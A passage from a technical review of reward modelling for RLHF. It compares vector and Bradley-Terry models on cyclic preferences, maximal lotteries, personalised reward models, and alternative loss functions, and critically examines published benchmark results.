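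A network that takes both answers as input together can also represent cycles, but comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 runs, and its prediction of which answer is better may change if their order is swapped. The vector model needs 100 runs, one per answer, and swapping the answers reverses the sign of the log odds.

Zhang and colleagues tested their vector model on preferences they had arranged into cycles, using UltraFeedback, a data set with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50% and 62.9% right. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs right in a cycle of three, so the best Bradley-Terry result is close to the limit. The experiment shows that the vector model can learn cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them.

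On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% for a model with 2 billion parameters, and from 90.6% to 91.9% for one with 8 billion. These are the best results from several vector lengths, which makes the smaller gain less convincing.

Results were mixed when the researchers used the models to train a language model. In all 12 comparisons, training with the vector model produced longer answers and a higher win rate against GPT-4-turbo, which was also the judge. After a correction for length, training with the Bradley-Terry model did better in 10 of the 12. This is weak evidence that ordinary preferences need more than one score.

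### Policies that nothing beats on average

A model that represents a cycle still doesn't identify a best answer, because a cycle has none. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose choosing a maximal lottery, which assigns each answer a probability. If one answer is drawn from a maximal lottery and another from any other set of probabilities, on average at least half of people prefer the first.

For Dan, Eve and Flo, the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of 1/3, like the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors. In the example with colours, it always picks blue, because blue beats both alternatives. Adding or removing green would not change that choice.

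Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. It uses a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, without converting the predictions into scores. It trains a policy against opponents drawn from the policy's earlier versions, to find one that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in ordinary RLHF.

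*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* also reports a theoretical advantage of maximal lotteries, which Gölz and colleagues proved. The result assumes that everyone's reward for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that their choices follow Bradley-Terry with the reward difference multiplied by η. A large η means that people nearly always pick the answer they prefer. In the worst case, the best possible average reward is at least about η times what the pooled fit achieves without a drift penalty. For a maximal lottery, the factor is at most about η/2, and no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller one.

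Both guarantees get weaker as η rises, because people who always pick their favourite reveal nothing about how much they care. A maximal lottery also doesn't help the minority with strong preferences in the earlier example, because A wins 51.4% of those votes and so the lottery always picks A.

Cycles with unequal majorities can produce stranger results. Suppose four people rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A and four rank C, A, B. A has the highest average win rate, so the pooled fit puts it first. The maximal lottery gives C a probability of 60%. It gives A and B 20% each, even though eight of the ten people prefer A to B. Because the policy chooses at random, two users with the same question may get opposing answers. This variety is welcome when users ask for a poem but harder to justify when they ask for medical advice.

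### Separate reward models

If the disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste, the most direct solution is to fit more than one ranking. Developers can divide annotators into groups and fit a reward model to each group, or fit one to each user, usually with shared components because no single user supplies enough comparisons. Halpern and colleagues avoid choosing groups in advance by fitting a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the observed shares. For the three-person cycle, three equally weighted rankings would match them exactly. A developer could then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or sample from the set.

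Accurate personal reward models may not be enough, however. *To Go Far, Go Together*, published in August 2026, argues that some users' rewards are much harder to optimise than others', even when the models predict their choices well. Its method, CurriPO, first trains a policy for a user whose reward is easy to optimise, then uses that policy as the starting point for a user whose reward is harder. It keeps all the policies and gives each user the one that their own reward model rates highest.

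In a test on simulated robots, scripted users wanted different running speeds. With 12 users and error-free feedback, average satisfaction was 0.341 when each user's policy was trained separately, 0.388 when exploration was also rewarded, and 0.514 with CurriPO. CurriPO took 1.1 hours to train, compared with 2.6 hours for the separate policies without the exploration reward. Speed is a convenient test because learning to run at a medium pace is a natural step towards running fast, whereas tastes in writing may not form such a sequence.

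Personalisation also has limits that better training won't remove. A new user has no history, so the developer still needs a default. Some decisions, such as which requests a model should refuse, affect people other than the user. And a system that always matches its user's views may reinforce them.

### The case for a single score

With a single score, the reward model runs once per answer, the developer has one quantity to optimise, and everyone's comparisons help fit the same function. Where annotators mostly agree, a more complicated model offers little benefit and has more parameters to fit.

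Majority cycles may also be uncommon. If every ranking of three options were equally likely, a large population would have a cycle about 8.8% of the time. Real opinions usually have more structure, which can rule out cycles. For example, majorities cannot form a cycle if people differ only in their ideal answer length and each prefers whichever answer is closer to that ideal. But rare cycles would only partly solve the problem, because the pooled fit ranked red above the majority's favourite in the colours example, which had no cycle.

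Evidence of cycles in individuals' preferences comes largely from psychology. In 1969, Amos Tversky reported that some people repeatedly made cyclic choices between gambles, though he had selected them because an earlier session suggested they might. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined his data and more than 20 other studies, and found that much of the data was consistent with people having rankings that are always transitive but can change from one choice to the next. Choices between gambles may be a poor guide to choices between essays, so a reliable estimate of how often people's preferences between AI outputs form cycles would need a separate experiment.

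Counting cycles would overstate how often people's preferences are circular, because random error also produces cycles. An annotator who picks at random produces a cycle in 25% of sets of three answers. One who follows the Bradley-Terry model does so 12.7% of the time when the answers score 2, 1 and 0. But under that model, cycles are equally likely to run in either direction, whatever the scores. If the same person judged the same three pairs many times and her cycles mostly ran one way, Bradley-Terry error could not explain it. This test isn't possible with most preference data, because annotators rarely judge a pair twice, and those who rank the answers cannot express a cycle.

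## Do other losses on the same comparisons give better reward models?

A developer can fit scores to comparisons with losses other than the log-sigmoid. Some use information that the log-sigmoid leaves out, such as how strongly an annotator preferred the winner. Others are designed to limit the damage from wrong labels, or to get the order right without predicting probabilities.

### The rival formulas

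As before, d is the winner's score minus the loser's. A margin loss subtracts a number m from d before applying the sigmoid, so a lead of m points counts as a tie. Usually, m is larger for stronger preferences. A scaled loss instead multiplies the logarithm by m, which has the same effect as including the pair m times in the data.

The hinge loss falls in a straight line until the winner leads by a set amount, here 1, and is zero from then on. The squared loss on the score difference is lowest at a lead of 1 and rises equally on either side, so a lead of 7 gives the same loss as a deficit of 5. A loss is symmetric if its values at score differences d and -d always add up to the same constant, as they do for the sigmoid and ramp losses.

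The third column below shows the size of the gradient when an annotator picks the answer that scores six points lower. The last column shows the score gap that fits best when 73% of a large group of annotators pick A.

| Loss | Formula | Push from a contradictory pick | Fitted gap for a 73% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + e^(-d)) | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Margin, m = 1 | log(1 + e^(m - d)) | 0.999 | 1.64 |
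| Scaled, m = 3 | m log(1 + e^(-d)) | 2.993 | 0.995 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 - d) | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | (d - 1)² | 14 | 0.46 |
| Sigmoid | 1 - sigmoid(d) | 0.002 | no limit |
| Ramp | (1 - d)/2, kept between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 or more |

The hinge loss fits a score gap of 1 to both a 51% majority and a 99% majority, so its scores don't show how divided people were. The sigmoid loss is the average-probability objective that Lambert warns against. The squared loss does preserve the share of people who preferred a response, which is (1 + d)/2 for a score gap of d, but it assumes that this share rises linearly with the gap. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, the squared loss implies that A beats C 96% of the time, compared with 88% under Bradley-Terry.

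Scaling the loss by m does not change the fitted gap if everyone feels equally strongly. If 73 people find A slightly better (m = 1) and 27 find B much better (m = 3), the weights are 73 and 81, and B gets the higher score. Scaling therefore gives more influence to a minority with strong preferences than plain comparisons do. It also assumes that "much better" means about the same to everyone, and that it should count three times as much as "slightly better".

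The names of these losses do not always match their formulas. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines a "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" that multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10, so it is a scaled loss rather than a margin loss. *AdaJudge* (2026) also weights pairs by strength of preference, but uses a square root, which makes the weights less extreme. It also adds a "focal" factor, a power of 1 - p, that reduces the influence of pairs the model already orders correctly.

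Hinge loss can also take soft labels. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) extends it by calculating the loss with each answer as the winner, then adding the two losses, each weighted by that answer's share of the label. For a tie, the combined loss is flat between d = -1 and d = 1, so training does not shrink a gap smaller than 1, whereas cross-entropy would pull the two scores together.

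### Using the strength of a preference

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced the scaled loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. (This is not the Wang behind ImplicitRM.) They compared it with the plain loss and with the margin loss introduced with Llama 2 a year earlier. For each task, 3 to 5 annotators read two responses, chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could mark both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie.

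The researchers kept the three most similar judgements per task and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of tasks where those three were still far apart, and another 22% where the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement, with large disagreements counting more), rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Most of that rise comes from the selection, because discarding judgements that disagree always raises agreement. The 0.489 is therefore the better guide to how far people agreed, while the 0.878 measures how consistent the remaining labels are.

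The reward models trained on these pairs started from either a language model with 70 billion parameters or a regression model that had already learned to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings of single responses. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Loss | From the language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

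The regression model alone scored 93.0, so only the scaled loss improved on it.

Wang and colleagues compare the losses at several score gaps to explain why the scaled loss performs better. Their figures are below, with the size of the gradient added in brackets.

| Model's gap (d) | Annotators' verdict | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Much better | 0.049 (0.047) | 0.693 (0.500) | 0.146 (0.142) |
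| 1 | Much better | 0.313 (0.269) | 2.127 (0.881) | 0.940 (0.807) |
| -3 | Slightly better | 3.049 (0.953) | 4.018 (0.982) | 3.049 (0.953) |
| -3 | Much better | 3.049 (0.953) | 6.002 (0.998) | 9.146 (2.858) |

Wang and colleagues point to the second row, where the model ranks the responses correctly but the margin loss is still 2.127. They suggest that such a high loss could drive the model away from correct predictions. The gradients don't support this very well, because in that row the margin and scaled losses have gradients of similar size, and both move the model towards correct predictions.

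The first and last rows show a bigger difference. When the model is badly wrong, the margin loss treats strong and slight preferences almost the same, because its gradient can't exceed 1. The scaled loss has a gradient three times as large for the strong preference. When the model already has a strong pair right by three points, the margin loss still has a gradient of 0.5, while the scaled loss has one close to zero. The scaled loss therefore concentrates training on serious mistakes, which probably matters more on a test that only counts correct orderings.

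Starting from ratings also helped all three losses. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a theoretical reason, which is that reducing the squared error on single answers also reduces an upper bound on how often pairs come out in the wrong order. In a simple version of the argument, if predicted ratings have a mean squared error of 0.25, at most 25% of pairs whose true ratings differ by two points can be in the wrong order. For pairs one point apart, the bound is 100%, so it rules nothing out. Comparisons may therefore help most on close pairs. In the HelpSteer2 data, annotators still had a consistent favourite in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses they had rated equally helpful.

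### Are the gaps larger than the noise?

RewardBench has 2,985 questions, so at an accuracy of about 92%, the choice of questions alone gives a score a standard error of roughly half a percentage point. The error on the difference between two models is harder to state because they answer the same questions and share many mistakes. Random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the new scoring layer, add more variation. Wang and colleagues report only one score for each setting, so we can't tell from their results how much variation the seeds add.

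They also used the test benchmark, RewardBench, to choose which results to report. For each training run they evaluated up to four saved versions of the model and kept the one with the highest score, and they tried three learning rates per setting. Every loss had the same advantage, but each reported score is the best of several noisy ones.

The best scaled model scored 93.7, but only 93.3 when it was retrained without 42 of the roughly 10,000 prompts, which had been found to overlap with RewardBench. If so small a change in the data can move the score by 0.4, the gap of 0.3 between the plain and margin losses in the right-hand column means little. The scaled loss beat the plain one by 1.2 points from one starting point and 1.0 from the other, so that advantage is more likely to be real, at least for this data set and this test.

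The choice of labels mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Removing the filter for widely spread judgements lowered the best scaled model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every annotation lowered it to 92.3.

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested eight losses on the same set of about 82,000 pairs, using a language model with 27 billion parameters. The table shows six of the losses.

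| Loss | RewardBench average | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 93.8 | 95.8 | 92.0 |
| Log-sigmoid with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 92.0 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Squared, with a target gap | 92.3 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| Single-answer classifier | 87.6 | 74.9 | 94.0 |

Several losses tied with the plain loss and none beat it, which is a safer reading of the results than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the plain loss is the best. The version with a temperature divides every score difference by a constant, and a network can cancel that by multiplying its scores by the same constant. The two losses therefore favour the same rankings, yet the models trained with them differed by 1.5 points on the Chat questions. The constant does affect training, but a gap of that size clearly doesn't require a different assumption about people.

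### Classifying answers one at a time

The classifier at the bottom of that table ignores how the answers were paired. It labels every winner 1 and every loser 0, then learns to predict the label from each answer alone. This is the separate-label loss from recommender systems, which Liu and colleagues also call "cross-entropy". It gives a terrible answer that beat a worse one a higher label than an excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one.

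Treating comparisons this way has a reasonable basis, although it looks crude and did badly in Liu and colleagues' test. If opponents are drawn at random, an answer's labels average to its win rate. With enough data and no constraints on the scores, the classifier would therefore rank the answers to a prompt in the same order as the pooled Bradley-Terry fit, which also follows average win rates. Differences between the two methods must come from limited data or limited models.

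Sun and colleagues found the classifier better in most of their experiments. They made more than 12,000 training runs, covering six language models, two data sets, six levels of annotation noise and four amounts of data, among other variations. The reward models were small networks on top of fixed text features. Because a classifier doesn't need pairs, they could also build one from decision trees. As in their test of cross-prompt pairs, the annotator was a reward model with noise added. They tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 answers and measuring how much the annotator's noise-free score improved.

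The label error rate ranged from 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. In a separate test with between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons, the classifiers did better at every size. The simulated annotator made errors in exactly the pattern that Bradley-Terry assumes, so its correct assumption about errors did not guarantee better results.

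Label quality may explain the contrast with Liu and colleagues' result. Most of their pairs match the highest-scoring of five answers with the lowest, as scored by a reward model, so few labels are likely to contradict its scores. This would put their data in the range where Sun and colleagues also favour Bradley-Terry. The results could also differ because Liu and colleagues trained the whole language model instead of a small network on top, or because they tested accuracy on pairs instead of the quality of selected answers.

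### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues defend classifiers by appealing to order consistency. A reward model is order-consistent if, for any two answers, it gives the higher score to the one with the higher true reward. Its scores are then an increasing function of the true rewards, and any such function gives the same best answer out of 500. On this view, a developer doesn't need the accurate probabilities that Bradley-Terry is meant to produce.

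Nobody observes the true order, so the researchers prove that a model which agrees closely enough with noisy labels also agrees with the true order most of the time. The model has to match more than 85% of the labels, which is impossible on new pairs if annotators err at random 20% of the time. Many of the researchers' own experiments do not meet this condition.

The principle fails for reinforcement learning, where the size of each reward gap matters too. Suppose there are two prompts, each with two answers that the starting model is equally likely to write. On the first prompt, the true reward gap is 0.1, so 52.5% of people prefer the better answer. On the second, the gap is 4, so 98.2% do. The hinge loss fits a gap of 1 to both. If β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 1, the trained policy writes the better answer 73.1% of the time on each prompt. This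 raises the average true reward by 0.02 on the first prompt and 0.92 on the second.

The log-sigmoid loss fits the true gaps, and its policy gains almost nothing on the first prompt but 1.93 on the second. A smaller β would bring the hinge policy closer to that gain on the second prompt, but would also push it further on the first, where people are almost evenly split.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* proves that if a reward model's scores put every answer in the right order, the best policy under the usual RLHF objective earns more true reward than the starting model. That policy multiplies the probabilities of better answers by larger factors, which raises the average true reward. The theorem sets no minimum for the increase, so it could be very small.

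### Losses that resist flipped labels

The same paper recommends symmetric losses for data with wrong labels. Suppose a fraction ε of the labels are reversed at random, and let K be the constant that the loss at d and the loss at -d add up to. The expected loss on the recorded labels is

(1 - ε) × loss(d) + ε × loss(-d) = (1 - 2ε) × loss(d) + εK.

As long as ε is below 0.5, this is the loss on the correct labels multiplied by 1 - 2ε, plus a constant. The same reward model therefore minimises both, and unlike with the flip correction, the developer doesn't need to know ε. If the error rate varies from pair to pair, as Xu and colleagues assume, the factor 1 - 2ε varies too, so error-prone pairs count for less. In principle, a flexible model would still learn the right order, provided no pair is mislabelled more than half the time.

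The experiment used 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was more likely to win. The table shows accuracy on new pairs after some of the labels were reversed.

| Loss | None reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |

These are large gains, but the networks made 100 passes through the data, which gave them ample opportunity to memorise wrong labels. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the log-sigmoid's score by 9 points here. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the smaller reward model lost only 0.9 points. Symmetric losses probably help much less if training stops after one pass.

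The second test trained language models directly on pairs, with the sigmoid loss in place of DPO's log-sigmoid. On UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the sigmoid version won 63.3% of comparisons against reference answers, and DPO won 60.3%. With 40% of the labels reversed, the figures were 60.7% and 55.5%. On HH-RLHF with the same share reversed, the gap was narrower, at 82.1% against 79.6%.

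Like the noise floor, the sigmoid loss gives almost no weight to a label that contradicts a wide gap between the model's scores, even if the label is right and the model is wrong. Both tests reversed labels at random, which can't reveal this risk.

### From benchmark accuracy to a better policy

RewardBench measures how often a reward model orders a pair of answers correctly. It does not measure the size of the gap between their scores, and its answers come from models other than the policy a developer is about to train. A loss that raises the benchmark score by a point might therefore not improve the policy.

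Wang and colleagues' own results give some reason for doubt. They turned the plain, margin and scaled losses into three versions of DPO and trained a policy with each. On Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult questions with a GPT-4 judge, the policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. The scaled loss had led on RewardBench, but its policy showed no clear lead here. But DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so this is only indirect evidence about reward models.

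For reinforcement learning they used only their strongest reward model, a scaled one. They had pushed its weights further in the direction training had moved them, which raised its RewardBench score to 94.1. With this reward model, the policy scored 58.6 on Arena Hard when trained with PPO and 85.0 when trained with REINFORCE, a far larger difference than any between the losses.

The quality of the reward model still made some difference. When they repeated the PPO training with an older reward model, which scored 88.8 on RewardBench, the policy reached only 49.3. The older model differed in its training data and underlying language model as well as its loss, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

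*SoliReward* (2025) compares losses for video reward models, and also compares the video generators trained on those reward models. Annotators had judged each video separately, for instance as deformed or not. One reward model learned from pairs with a clear winner and from ties between two good videos. Another used a loss that treats ties as a third outcome, and its data also included 150,000 ties between two bad videos. The second reward model was less accurate, and the policy trained on it produced less realistic people. The researchers attribute this to the added ties, because two videos labelled deformed may be deformed to very different degrees, and the loss trains the model to score them as equals.
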